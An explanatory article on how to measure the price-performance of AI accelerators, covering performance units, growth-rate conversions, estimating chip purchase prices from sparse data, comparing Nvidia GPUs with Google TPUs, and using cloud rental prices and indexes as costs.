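# Measuring the price-performance of AI hardware: methods and pitfalls

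## What a price-performance figure measures

The price-performance of AI hardware is the computing performance that a dollar buys. The hardware consists mainly of accelerators, which are chips built or adapted for the arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Developers use accelerators for training, which sets a model's parameters (the numbers inside it) from data, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025.

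Computation has become cheaper even though accelerators have become more expensive. Nvidia's flagship chip cost $5,700 in 2016 (the P100) and $34,000 in 2022 (the H100), but Epoch AI estimates that the H100 performs 17 times as much computation per dollar.

Forecasters of AI progress follow price-performance because they expect progress to depend on computing power, or "compute". Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls scaling compute "the key to AI progress". A forecaster can estimate future compute by multiplying developers' probable spending by the compute a dollar will then buy. Small differences in the assumed rate of improvement compound over time. Published doubling times range from under two years to more than four. If price-performance grows 49% a year, a constant budget buys 54 times as much compute after ten years; if it doubles every four years, the same budget buys less than six times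 as much.

Price-performance also matters to policymakers, because several governments impose requirements on models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and more developers can afford that amount as prices fall. A training run at the threshold that costs $100 million today would cost about $14 million in five years if price-performance grew 49% a year, and $25 million if it doubled every two and a half years.

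### Performance and price

The usual unit of performance is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. A speed in FLOP/s means little without the number format, which sets how many bits the chip uses to store each value. Common formats have shrunk from 32 bits (FP32) to 16, 8 and 4 (FP16, FP8, FP4), and as a rough rule each halving doubles a chip's speed. An analyst who compares an old chip in FP32 with a new one in FP8 therefore finds about a fourfold gain from the shorter numbers alone, which only helps developers whose models work in 8 bits.

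Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures every GPU at FP32. This keeps the comparison consistent but leaves out the speed that newer chips gain from shorter number formats. Epoch AI's series on quarterly chip purchases since 2023 instead uses Total Processing Performance, which multiplies operations per second by the bit length of the operation.

Epoch AI's series uses peak performance, the highest speed on a chip's specification sheet. Real workloads run slower, by a margin that depends on the software, the model and the network around the chip. Stated speeds are easy to mistake for measured ones. For example, Our World in Data describes its performance numbers as coming from benchmark tests, but the Epoch AI dataset behind them lists technical specifications.

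An analyst has to decide how much of the system to include in the price. Epoch AI estimates that four chip designers spent roughly $53 billion on accelerator components in 2025. That sum covers processors, packaging, memory and boards, but excludes network switches, host processors, storage, cooling, power delivery, buildings and land, all of which someone must also pay for before the chips can run.

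The analyst also has to choose between a purchase price, a rental price per chip-hour and the total cost of ownership, which covers buying, housing, powering and running the hardware over its life. The choice changes the unit. A chip with a speed of 10^15 FLOP/s and a purchase price of $26,000 delivers about 3.8 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. If the same chip rents for $2 an hour, a dollar buys 1,800 seconds of use, or 1.8 × 10^18 operations. Comparing the two results requires assumptions about how many years the chip will run and what it costs to keep running.

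Even the purchase price of a single chip varies by source and year. Epoch AI's overview gives the H100's release price as $34,000, while its quarterly series uses $30,000 for 2023, $28,000 for 2024 and $26,000 for 2025. Using $26,000 instead of $34,000 raises the H100's price-performance by 31%.

Comparisons between companies are harder still. In the quarterly series, Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price, and Nvidia's newer GB300 offers 2.3 times. But Epoch AI prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, including Nvidia's margin, and Google's at roughly what Google pays its manufacturing partners. Epoch AI acknowledges that this makes Google's chips look better. An unknown part of the gap therefore comes from the difference in pricing methods.

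### What limits a chip's speed

Peak performance measures only how fast a chip can do arithmetic. The chip also has to fetch numbers from memory, at a rate known as its memory bandwidth, and exchange results with other chips. Whichever of the three is slowest for a given job limits how fast the job runs.

Language models read and write text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) divides a request into two phases. The chip first processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, which requires a lot of arithmetic, and then generates the answer one token at a time, which requires a lot of memory bandwidth.

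A simplified calculation shows that memory bandwidth can limit a chip to far fewer tokens per second than its arithmetic speed would allow. A model with 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each occupies 70 gigabytes, and the chip must read all of them to produce the next token. At 3.5 terabytes per second, each read takes 20 milliseconds, so a single user can receive at most 50 tokens per second. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a chip that performs 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s has enough arithmetic speed for about 14,000 tokens per second. Doubling the chip's peak performance would therefore not speed up generation for a single user. Operators close part of this gap by serving many users at once, so that each read of the parameters produces a token for every user.

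Communication between chips becomes a limit when a model is too large for one chip. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters, so operators spread it over many chips. Tensor parallelism, a common way to do this, divides each layer's arithmetic among the chips, which then have to combine their results at every layer.

These limits affect measured trends as well as single jobs. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) built an index for Epoch AI that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Li applied the index to chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) and found that capacity for agentic inference, in which models use software tools to work through tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured in 8-bit arithmetic alone grew 2.6-fold. The difference comes from the choice of performance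 measure, not from what buyers paid.

### Growth rates, price declines and doubling times

Authors report trends in three forms: a yearly growth rate in performance per dollar, a yearly fall in the price of a fixed amount of performance, or a doubling time. With growth written as a fraction g, the doubling time T in years is

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

Epoch AI's quarterly series grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, a doubling time of about 1.7 years (ln 2 / ln 1.49 = 0.693 / 0.399). The 90% confidence interval for the growth rate is 36% to 66% a year, which corresponds to doubling times of 2.3 to 1.4 years.

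A yearly price decline d converts to growth in performance per dollar as

g = 1 / (1 − d) − 1

If hardware prices fall 24% in a year, performance that cost a dollar now costs 76 cents, so a dollar buys 1/0.76 = 1.32 times as much. Price-performance has therefore grown 32%, not 24%. Using 24% to calculate the doubling time gives 3.2 years instead of the correct 2.5.

| Yearly growth in performance per dollar | Equivalent yearly price decline | Doubling time |
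|---|---|---|
| 19% | 16% | 4.0 years |
| 32% | 24% | 2.5 years |
| 49% | 33% | 1.7 years |
| 100% | 50% | 1.0 year |

The formulas can also be used to check published numbers. Epoch AI's overview states that leading chips gain roughly 40% in energy efficiency each year and double in efficiency about every 2.7 years. Efficiency that grows 40% a year doubles in 2.1 years, while doubling in 2.7 years requires growth of 29% a year, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or come from a different calculation.

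When a source gives separate doubling times for performance and cost, subtracting cost's growth rate from performance's gives the growth rate of price-performance. Epoch AI has reported that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months and their acquisition cost every 13 months. Performance per dollar for the whole machine therefore grew by 12/9 − 12/13 = 0.41 doublings a year, or one doubling every 2.4 years.

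Inflation needs one more conversion. Nominal dollars are the sums that buyers actually paid; constant dollars restate those sums at the prices of one chosen year. For performance per dollar,

1 + growth in constant dollars = (1 + growth in nominal dollars) × (1 + inflation)

Adjusting for inflation raises the measured growth in price-performance, because a chip whose price stays at $30,000 while other prices rise has become cheaper relative to other goods. Epoch AI's series grew 45% a year in nominal dollars and 49% in constant dollars, with inflation a little under 3%. The doubling times are 1.9 and 1.7 years, respectively. Both Epoch AI and Our World in Data adjust with the US consumer price index. Our World in Data explains that no comprehensive price index for AI goods exists, and that consumer prices at least indicate what else the money could have bought. The nominal rate is the right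 one for a budget fixed in ordinary dollars.

### Technology, budgets and purchases

People use price-performance figures to learn how fast chip technology is improving, how much computing a budget will buy, or which chip to buy today, and each purpose requires a different figure.

To measure technological progress, an analyst should compare chips at release, on one measure of performance, and count each design once however well it sold. Epoch AI's overview gives a doubling time of roughly 2.5 years across chip generations since the early 2010s. The sample should include many chips, because two flagships give a poor estimate of the trend. The H100's 17-fold advantage over the P100, spread over six years, works out to 60% a year and a doubling time of 1.5 years, much faster than the longer trend.

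For budgets, what matters is the mix of chips that buyers actually get. Epoch AI's quarterly series adds up the performance of all the chips in a quarter's sales and divides by all the money spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units) / Σ (price × units)

This average grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300. It can also change for reasons unrelated to engineering. In the first quarter of 2025, buyers spent $4.4 billion on the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market under US export controls and that offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Epoch AI's figures for that quarter give an average of 1.60 times the H100's 2025 level, or 1.75 without the H20. The H20 belongs in the average when forecasting the world's computing capacity,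 but not when studying chip technology.

A buyer choosing a chip today needs to know how fast each available system runs the intended model at the price on offer, and a trend is of little use for that. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026), in *The Iron(wood) Throne*, report that Google's TPUv7 delivered up to 50% better performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300 when running one model, Qwen 3.5 397B, in FP8. This result is useful to someone who plans to serve a similar model in a similar way, but it is weak evidence about other work. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), a set of inference tests from the University of Edinburgh and Imperial College London, notes that "the cheapest chip and the fastest are rarely the same". Performance also depends on the rest of the system. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, by the investment firm Wing, collects cases in which engineers changed one part of a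 system without changing the chip's arithmetic speed. The gains in output ranged from 1.9-fold for more bandwidth to 19-fold for better software.

### The falling cost of a benchmark score

Hardware price-performance often appears alongside a much faster trend, the fall in the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks). In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated for Epoch AI that this cost has fallen about 13-fold a year. They found the cheapest model able to reach each score at successive dates, on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. On one of these, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science called GPQA Diamond, a score of 75% cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model matched that score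 for 0.04 cents per question, a 725-fold drop.

Hardware can explain only a small part of that. At 49% growth a year, chips become 1.8 times as cost-effective in 18 months. The rest must come from smaller models that score as well as larger ones did, software that runs them more efficiently, and changes in what AI companies charge. Roodman and Bye find that costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, and suggest that its developer can briefly charge a premium before competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the yearly fall at five- to tenfold and also attributes it to a mix of economic forces, better algorithms and hardware. The earlier estimates it cites range from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance.

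Confusing the two trends leads to large errors. Over two years, 13-fold annual progress compounds to a factor of 169, while 49% annual growth in hardware price-performance compounds to one of 2.2. A developer planning to spend a fixed sum on chips in two years should expect about twice the computing that the same sum buys today.

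## Finding the purchase price of accelerators that have no list price

Data-center accelerators seldom have a public price. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the buyers are mostly companies and authorized distributors, which negotiate bulk deals that may include customized hardware. Nvidia typically announces its top chips without a retail price. The DGX A100, an eight-GPU server that launched at $199,000 in 2020, may be its last flagship AI product to have one, according to *Methodology*, Epoch AI's documentation of its chip sales estimates.

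Many chips also reach their buyers inside larger products. Nvidia sells most of its Blackwell chips in the NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs with host processors and networking. Google and Amazon designed their chips mainly for their own data centers, so for years those chips had no market price. Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, a chip company that handles the physical design and places the manufacturing orders. CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU 'Groundbreaking' Deals To Drive AI Capacity* reports that the two companies have a long-term agreement covering future TPUs, but they negotiate the prices privately.

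Even an invoice may not show a chip's net cost to its buyer. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, argue that Nvidia would rather invest in its AI customers than cut prices and lower its profit margins. They estimate that OpenAI has saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips because it could threaten to buy TPUs instead. Counting that saving as a discount raises performance per dollar by 43% (1/0.7 = 1.43). Sellers can also take on some of a buyer's financial risk. Campbell and Pau report in *Inside Broadcom's Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips* that Broadcom is financially backstopping a $35 billion chip order that will supply Anthropic with computing capacity.

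### Press reports, listings and executives' statements

Press reports sometimes give the price a buyer paid. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Nvidia's H20 sold for $12,000 to $15,000 per card. Such reports describe particular buyers at particular times, and often don't make clear what the price covers. In March 2024 CNBC cited analysts' estimates of $25,000 to $40,000 for an H100, without distinguishing chips from servers. Six months later, after a recent price cut, the Financial Times cited a figure of $20,000 to $23,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

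The price also depends on the buyer. Apple, which buys less AI hardware than the largest cloud companies, reportedly paid $3.7 million to $4 million for each GB300 rack. The bank HSBC estimated a price of $3 million.

Resellers' listings are easier to find, but they show asking prices, not what large customers pay. In a small set of listings that Epoch AI collected, H100 servers were listed at about $35,000 per GPU, with no clear trend over time. Other sources put the chip itself in the low to mid $20,000s by 2024 and 2025. An analyst who relied on the listings would overstate the price and miss its decline.

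Executives occasionally disclose unit sales and revenue, which together give an average price. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) outside China for $100 billion, an average of $25,000 each. Both totals look rounded. If Huang rounded the units to the nearest million and the revenue to the nearest $10 billion, the true average could be anywhere from $21,000 to $30,000. Epoch AI's estimate of Hopper revenue, about $126 billion, suggests an average closer to $30,000. The average also combines two products with different prices. The H200 has more memory than the H100 and probably costs about $4,000 more.

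Executives may also count chips in an unexpected way. Huang put Blackwell shipments at 6 million GPUs, but he was counting dies (separate pieces of silicon), and each Blackwell package contains two. Dividing revenue by 6 million would give half the price of a package, which is what customers buy.

### Dividing a total by the number of chips

Dividing an order's value by the number of chips gives an average price. Analysts estimated that Nvidia earned over $12 billion from about 1 million H20s in 2024, or roughly $12,000 each, which agrees with the prices Reuters reported.

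Dividing the value of an order by the number of chips gives the wrong price if the two figures come from different deals. The Decoder's *Anthropic places $21 billion order for Google chips via Broadcom* reports that Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPU racks, and also mentions a deal with Google for up to 1 million TPUs. Dividing $21 billion by 1 million gives $21,000 per TPU. But Patel and colleagues report that Anthropic will rent about 600,000 of those TPUs through Google's cloud, so the $21 billion does not cover them.

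Dividing a server's price by its number of accelerators overstates the price of each one, because the total includes the server's other parts. SemiAnalysis estimated in May 2023 that an eight-GPU H100 server cost about $270,000, or $34,000 per GPU. It put the GPUs themselves at $195,000, or $24,000 each, so the division overstates the chip's price by 38%. The gap looks even larger for the A100, since the DGX A100's list price works out to $25,000 per GPU, while CNBC reported about $10,000 for a standalone A100 in 2023. However, those two prices are three years apart.

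Analysts can subtract the cost of a rack's other parts from its price, but that takes judgment. For the GB200, the GB300's predecessor, Epoch AI found rack prices of $36,000 to $49,000 per GPU. It settled on $33,000 to $42,000 after allowing for networking and for components that other companies supply, and it calls the width of that range "somewhat unprincipled".

Dividing a company's revenue by its shipments has a similar problem. Nvidia reports data-center computing revenue every quarter, but that revenue includes some server parts and a little software and cloud income.

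A more serious risk is circular reasoning. Shipment counts often come from dividing revenue by an assumed price, as Epoch AI's do for Nvidia and AMD. Dividing revenue by those counts returns the assumed price. Only an independent count, such as Huang's, adds information. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that after the group fixed a bug that had set Nvidia's 2024 and 2025 prices too high, its model estimated that Nvidia had sold more H100s and H200s than Huang's count suggested. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions slightly to lower the estimate.

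### Adding a margin to the production cost

An analyst can also estimate what a chip costs to make and add the seller's profit. For TPUs, Epoch AI adds up the logic die (the silicon that does the arithmetic), the memory, the packaging that joins them, and auxiliary items such as power delivery, circuit boards and testing. This list of costs is the bill of materials. Gross margin is the share of the price that remains after production cost, so

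price = production cost / (1 − gross margin)

A chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500 at a 60% margin. Adding 60% to the cost would give only $1,600.

When margins are high, a small error in the assumed margin changes the estimated price substantially. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200, the GPU in GB200 systems, costs about $6,400 to make, with a range of $5,700 to $7,300. At a 75% margin the price is $25,600, and at 80% it is $32,000. The five-point increase in margin raises the price by 25%, nearly as much as moving from the bottom to the top of the cost range. Using the full range of both costs and margins gives a price between $22,800 and $36,500. Analysts may know a company's margin across many products but usually don't know its margin on one chip.

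Price estimates for the same chip can differ widely. Epoch AI's median estimate for Google's TPU v7 is $12,000. Two outside estimates are close, at $12,000 and $13,000, but a semiconductor research firm put the price at $8,000.

### How two studies from 2026 handled prices

Epoch AI's quarterly series on chip purchases covers 24 accelerators and uses one representative purchase price for each. The price covers the card or module but not the rest of the server, and reflects what buyers paid around the time the chip began to ship in volume. For Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, Epoch AI draws on reported transactions, executives' statements and order values. For Google and Amazon, it uses what the companies pay their manufacturing partners.

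Where Epoch AI has only a range, it takes the geometric mean, the square root of the low price times the high price. This is slightly lower than the ordinary average: for a range of $27,000 to $35,000, it gives $30,700 instead of $31,000. The H100 and H200, which the series combines, are the only chips whose price varies by year. The series' prices for them are close to the geometric means of the ranges in Epoch AI's sales methodology:

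| Year | Estimated range | Geometric mean | Price in the quarterly series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $27,000–$35,000 | $30,700 | $30,000 |
| 2024 | $25,000–$32,000 | $28,200 | $28,000 |
| 2025 | $22,000–$30,000 | $25,600 | $26,000 |

All the other chips keep a single price, so the series misses later discounts. Their performance per dollar changes only with the adjustment for inflation, which raises the GB200's from 1.72 to 1.76 times the H100's 2025 level between late 2024 and late 2025.

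Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT studied 102 Nvidia data-center GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. They collected release prices from online databases such as TechPowerUp and VideoCardz and from other sources, including an Epoch AI dataset, so their prices are not fully independent of Epoch AI's.

The MIT researchers found prices for 68 of the 102 GPUs and dropped the other third from their per-dollar analysis. They had prices for 41 of the 55 GPUs (75%) with GDDR, a cheaper type of memory common in graphics cards, but for only 27 of the 47 (57%) with high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia's dedicated data-center designs use high-bandwidth memory, so prices are missing more often for the chips that matter most for AI.

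The study's results can be used to partly check whether these gaps distorted the trend. For the 68 GPUs with known prices, FP16 performance per dollar grew by a factor of 1.408 a year and price by a factor of 1.148, so performance grew by a factor of 1.408 × 1.148 = 1.616, or 61.6% a year. Performance across all 102 GPUs grew by 62.3% a year, so the priced GPUs were typical in their performance growth. This is only a partial check because it doesn't test whether the missing prices rose at a different rate from the known ones.

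Missing prices also affected a separate analysis of each year's best-performing GPU. The researchers considered only GPUs with a published price, and the H100 NVL represented 2023. When they later compared Nvidia with AMD and Intel without using prices, they replaced the H100 NVL with a version of the H100 SXM.

### Repricing Google's TPU

Epoch AI's series mixes procurement prices with market prices, which favors Google's TPU v6e over Nvidia's GB300. The TPU scores 5.88 and the GB300 scores 2.33, on a scale where an H100 at its 2025 price scores 1. The TPU's score is based on a price of about $4,100, Epoch AI's median estimate of what Google pays Broadcom.

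To compare the two chips' prices, we can assume that an outside customer bought the v6e from a seller with Nvidia's gross margin. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's overall margin on GPUs at about 75%. Applying that figure to a TPU is an assumption, and the resulting price depends on which cost we add the margin to.

| Basis for the TPU v6e's price | Price | Score | Relative to the GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Google pays Broadcom | $4,100 | 5.88 | 2.5 times |
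| Manufacturing cost plus a 75% margin | $7,000 | 3.44 | 1.5 times |
| Price at which the two chips tie | $10,350 | 2.33 | equal |
| What Google pays Broadcom plus a 75% margin | $16,400 | 1.47 | 0.6 times |

Adding a 75% margin to the TPU v6e's manufacturing cost, which Epoch AI estimates at $1,600 to $1,900, gives a price of about $7,000 and keeps the TPU ahead. Adding the same margin to what Google pays Broadcom would give $16,400 and reverse the ranking. The lower price is more comparable to Nvidia's because it includes only one profit margin. The higher price would include two, since Broadcom already earns a margin of roughly 60%, while Nvidia designs its own chips and has no equivalent partner to pay.

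Uncertainty about the costs does not change either result. Across Epoch AI's cost ranges, the v6e scores between 1.2 and 1.8 with two margins and between 3.2 and 3.8 with one margin. The GB300 scores between 2.1 and 2.6 across its price range of $38,000 to $49,000.

The margin itself matters more. The two chips tie if the single margin on the v6e is 83%. Nvidia may earn about that much on some products. A GB200 price of $37,000 and a B200 production cost of $6,400 imply an 83% margin, although the price may include some server parts.

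### Evidence from Google's outside sales

Google now sells TPUs to outside buyers, though Epoch AI's series does not yet include those sales. Patel and colleagues report that Anthropic agreed to buy 400,000 TPU v7s, a newer design than the v6e, for about $10 billion in finished racks. That is about $25,000 per chip, including its share of the rack.

The price Anthropic pays for TPU v7 chips is evidence against the calculation that reversed the ranking. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays $12,000 for each chip. At a 75% margin, a chip would sell for $48,000 without a rack, almost twice what Anthropic pays per chip with the rack included.

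If the v6e sold for the same multiple of Google's cost as the v7 (25/12, or about 2.1), it would cost around $8,500 and score 2.8, still ahead of the GB300. The true score should be higher, because part of the $25,000 pays for the rack. But Epoch AI estimates that Google pays between $9,800 and $14,700 for a v7, which puts the v6e's score between 2.3 and 3.5, so it could still tie with the GB300.

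An analyst can also calculate the v7's price-performance directly. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) gives its peak performance as 4,614 trillion FLOP/s in FP8. Multiplying by 8 bits and dividing by $25,000 gives 1.48 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar. This is about 2.4 times the H100's figure of about 6.1 × 10^11 at its 2025 price.

That score includes the cost of the rack, so it should be compared with a GB300 score that also includes it. HSBC's estimate and Apple's reported purchases put a GB300 rack at $42,000 to $55,000 per GPU, which gives a score of 2.4 at the lower price and 1.8 at the higher. At these prices, the v7's performance per dollar ranges from equal to the GB300's to a third higher. This advantage is much smaller than the v6e's 2.5-fold lead in Epoch AI's series.

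Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, compare Google's costs with an outside buyer's. In one of their tests, the TPU v7 generated 50% more tokens per dollar than a B200 at the outside buyer's total cost of ownership, and 77% more at Google's. The chip's speed is the same in both cases, so the outside buyer pays about 17% more per chip-hour (18% if calculated from the rounded figures). If both pay the same for power and hosting, the markup on the hardware must be more than 17%.

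Anthropic may pay a lower price than other customers will, since its order is very large and Google is one of its investors. Further sales may not reveal the price of a bare chip either. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, describes the product as a complete system of hardware, system software, compilers and optical networking (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'*).

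### Stating a price and its uncertainty

A price estimate should come with a range, because any error in the price carries over to performance per dollar. Epoch AI's range for the H100 in 2025 is $22,000 to $30,000. Performance per dollar could therefore be up to 18% higher or 13% lower than at the midpoint of $26,000.

When several inputs are uncertain, analysts can combine them by simulation. For TPUs, Epoch AI repeatedly draws values for revenue, production mix, manufacturing cost and margin from their ranges, then reports the median result and a 90% interval. It treats prices as log-normally distributed, so a price more than twice the median is as likely as one less than half the median.

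The estimate should also include the date of the price and specify whether the dollars are nominal or constant. Del Sozzo and colleagues use release prices in nominal dollars. Epoch AI's series uses prices from when a chip began to ship in volume, converted to 2025 dollars, so prices from the two studies need adjusting before they can be compared.

Pricing every chip on the same basis can matter more for a trend than pricing each one accurately. If every price is 20% too high, the growth rate does not change. But suppose performance per dollar grows 49% a year, and an analyst prices the first chip by itself but prices a chip released two years later as a share of the server's price. With the 38% server premium from the H100 example, measured growth falls to 27% a year (1.49/√1.38 = 1.27).

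A complete entry for the H100 could read "$26,000 (range $22,000 to $30,000), average price in 2025, nominal dollars, module only, estimated from press reports and Nvidia's disclosures." The $26,000 may be somewhat more than buyers paid for the module itself, because Epoch AI raised its Hopper price ranges for 2024 and 2025 partly to account for server parts that Nvidia's revenue may include.

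## Using cloud rental prices as the cost

Because purchase prices require so much estimation, many researchers use rental prices instead. A rental price is what a cloud customer pays to use one chip for one hour. Many cloud companies publish current prices, and some rent out chips that few customers can buy, such as Amazon's Trainium.

*Terabyte-Scale Analytics in the Blink of an Eye* (2025), a study of database queries on GPUs, uses Microsoft Azure's pay-as-you-go prices from March 2025 as its costs. A machine with eight H100s then cost about three times as much per hour as one with eight of the older A100s. The A100 machine was slower but answered 1.72 times as many queries per dollar. The H100 machine was therefore about 1.74 times as fast (3/1.72), and the ranking would have reversed if Azure had charged less than about 1.74 times the A100 machine's price for it.

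Rental prices can also put a value on hardware that researchers use for free. *AquiLLM* (2026) describes a question-answering system for scientists that ran on one H100 under a grant-funded allocation, and lists commercial rates for the same chip so that other groups can estimate their costs.

### What the rent covers

Rent has to cover the rest of the server as well as the chip, plus the network, the building, electricity, staff, financing and the provider's profit. For example, Oracle rents out AMD's MI355X accelerators in machines that each contain eight of them, along with 128 processor cores, 3 terabytes of system memory, 61 terabytes of local storage and a fast network connection.

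Providers must also recover the cost of hours when their chips sit idle. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026) models the cost of an eight-GPU server, excluding electricity. In this model, each hour of GPU use costs $1.90 if the GPUs are busy 90% of the time and $3.40 if they are busy half the time. Rental prices therefore depend partly on how much of the time providers' GPUs are in use.

The hourly price excludes some costs. The rates in *AquiLLM* leave out storage, networking and engineers' time. SemiAnalysis includes these costs in an update to its GPU cloud ratings, along with those of support, setup, debugging and unreliable hardware. The same job can therefore cost different amounts at two providers with the same hourly price.

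Rental prices make it easier to compare Nvidia's chips with Google's and Amazon's, because outside customers pay rental prices for all three companies' chips. Using them avoids the mix of market and procurement prices in Epoch AI's series.

### From a price per chip-hour to operations per dollar

Cloud companies often quote a price for a whole machine, so an analyst first has to divide by the number of chips. Signal65's *From Dense to Mixture of Experts*, a comparison of inference hardware, cites list prices from the cloud company CoreWeave of $42.00 an hour for a GB200 machine with four GPUs and $50.44 for an H200 machine with eight. Per GPU, the GB200 costs $10.50 an hour and the H200 $6.31, even though the GB200 machine as a whole is cheaper.

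An hour has 3,600 seconds, so

operations per dollar = FLOP/s × 3,600 / price per chip-hour

SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* gives the GB200's peak FP8 performance as 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, without sparsity. A dollar buys 1.7 × 10^18 operations at CoreWeave's list price, and 4.5 × 10^18 at the retail rate of $4.00 an hour that SemiAnalysis uses. Both results assume that the chip runs at peak speed for every hour the customer pays for. A customer who uses it for only 60% of those hours gets at most 60% as many operations.

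### Choosing among rental prices

Cloud companies rent out chips on three main kinds of terms. On-demand customers can start and stop when they like, and reserved customers commit to a fixed period. Spot customers use spare capacity, which the provider can take back at short notice.

*Spotlight* (2026) compares H100 prices at Amazon, Google and Microsoft in June 2026. On-demand prices averaged $10.08 per GPU-hour and spot prices $2.87, so a dollar bought 3.5 times as much computing on the spot market. On-demand prices ranged from $6.88 to $12.29, and spot prices from $1.78 to $4.98.

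Interruptions reduce the saving from spot capacity. If a job needs 25% more hours because it has to repeat some of its work, the effective price rises from $2.87 to $3.59. Spot prices can also rise in a shortage. SemiAnalysis's *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that in early 2026 customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for B200s on the spot market.

Reserved contracts usually cost less than on-demand use. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives H100 prices for January 2026 of $2.20 to $3.00 an hour on demand and $1.50 to $2.05 on a one-year contract, typically with 25% paid in advance. Using the midpoint of the contract range instead of the on-demand midpoint raises performance per dollar by 46%.

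Longer commitments usually lower the hourly price, but the price also depends on when the contract was signed. SemiAnalysis found that some customers renewed H100 contracts in early 2026 at the rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier. Analysts should therefore record a contract's signing date as well as its length.

The largest cloud companies, often called hyperscalers, charge more for GPUs than "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialize in renting them out. In September 2026, *AquiLLM* found on-demand H100s at $2 to $3.50 an hour from specialist providers and $7 to $11 from Microsoft and Amazon. At the midpoints of those ranges, the hyperscalers cost 3.3 times as much. SemiAnalysis attributes their higher prices to their customers, who are mainly large enterprises. An analyst who used hyperscaler prices for early years and neocloud prices for later ones would find a roughly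 threefold improvement in price-performance even if the chips and each provider's prices had stayed the same.

Customers often pay less than the advertised price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of neocloud transactions with 36 advertised rates in mid-October 2026. The median advertised rate was $3.53 an hour, 29% above the transaction index. Differences between the two samples of providers may explain part of that gap.

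Disclosed contracts can provide a transacted price. According to SiliconANGLE's *QumulusAI and the shift from GPU scarcity to GPU efficiency* (2026), the neocloud QumulusAI signed three-year agreements worth more than $124 million for 1,280 Blackwell GPUs. Dividing by the number of GPU-hours in three years gives

$124 million / (1,280 × 3 × 8,760 hours) = $3.69 per GPU-hour

This assumes the customers pay for every GPU for the full three years. If some GPUs start late or the fees cover extra services, the price per hour of computing will differ.

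### What rental price indexes sample

A rental price index combines many prices into one series, but indexes for the same chip can measure different markets. The CF Benchmarks index uses only on-demand quotes for the H100 SXM, the version built for multi-GPU servers, and excludes hyperscalers. It reflects new quotes immediately because it does not average prices over several days.

SemiAnalysis publishes two series of H100 rental prices. For the one-year contract series, it surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers each month and reports the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile. It argues that most rental business takes place under contracts of six months or longer, at prices that the two sides negotiate privately and seldom publish.

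The second series, the Spot-Contract Composite Index, is an hourly average of prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds and online marketplaces, combined with contract surveys. SemiAnalysis gives hyperscalers more weight, rejects implausible jumps and reuses a provider's last price for a limited time when a new one is missing. These rules keep the index steady when sources are added or drop out, but they can delay its response to a real change in the market.

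Some indexes also convert different chips into a common unit. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes a plan by the exchange operator CME Group and the data company Silicon Data for futures contracts that would let traders fix the price of computing in advance. The unit is one hour of an H100 running in FP16, and a preset coefficient converts other chips into H100-hours. A single coefficient per chip cannot reflect how much a chip's speed relative to the H100 varies between workloads.

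### How scarcity changes the result

Rental prices rise when demand for chips exceeds supply, so a chip's measured price-performance can fall even though the chip has not changed. SemiAnalysis' price data for one-year H100 contracts show this effect. The table uses the midpoint of each price range and a peak FP8 performance of 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

| Period | One-year contract price per hour | Midpoint | Operations per dollar | Composite index |
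|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | $1.80–$2.10 | $1.95 | 3.7 × 10^18 | $3.60 |
| July 2025 | $1.70–$2.00 | $1.85 | 3.9 × 10^18 | $2.79 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–$1.95 | $1.70 | 4.2 × 10^18 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–$2.05 | $1.78 | 4.1 × 10^18 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–$2.70 | $2.35 | 3.1 × 10^18 | $2.80 |

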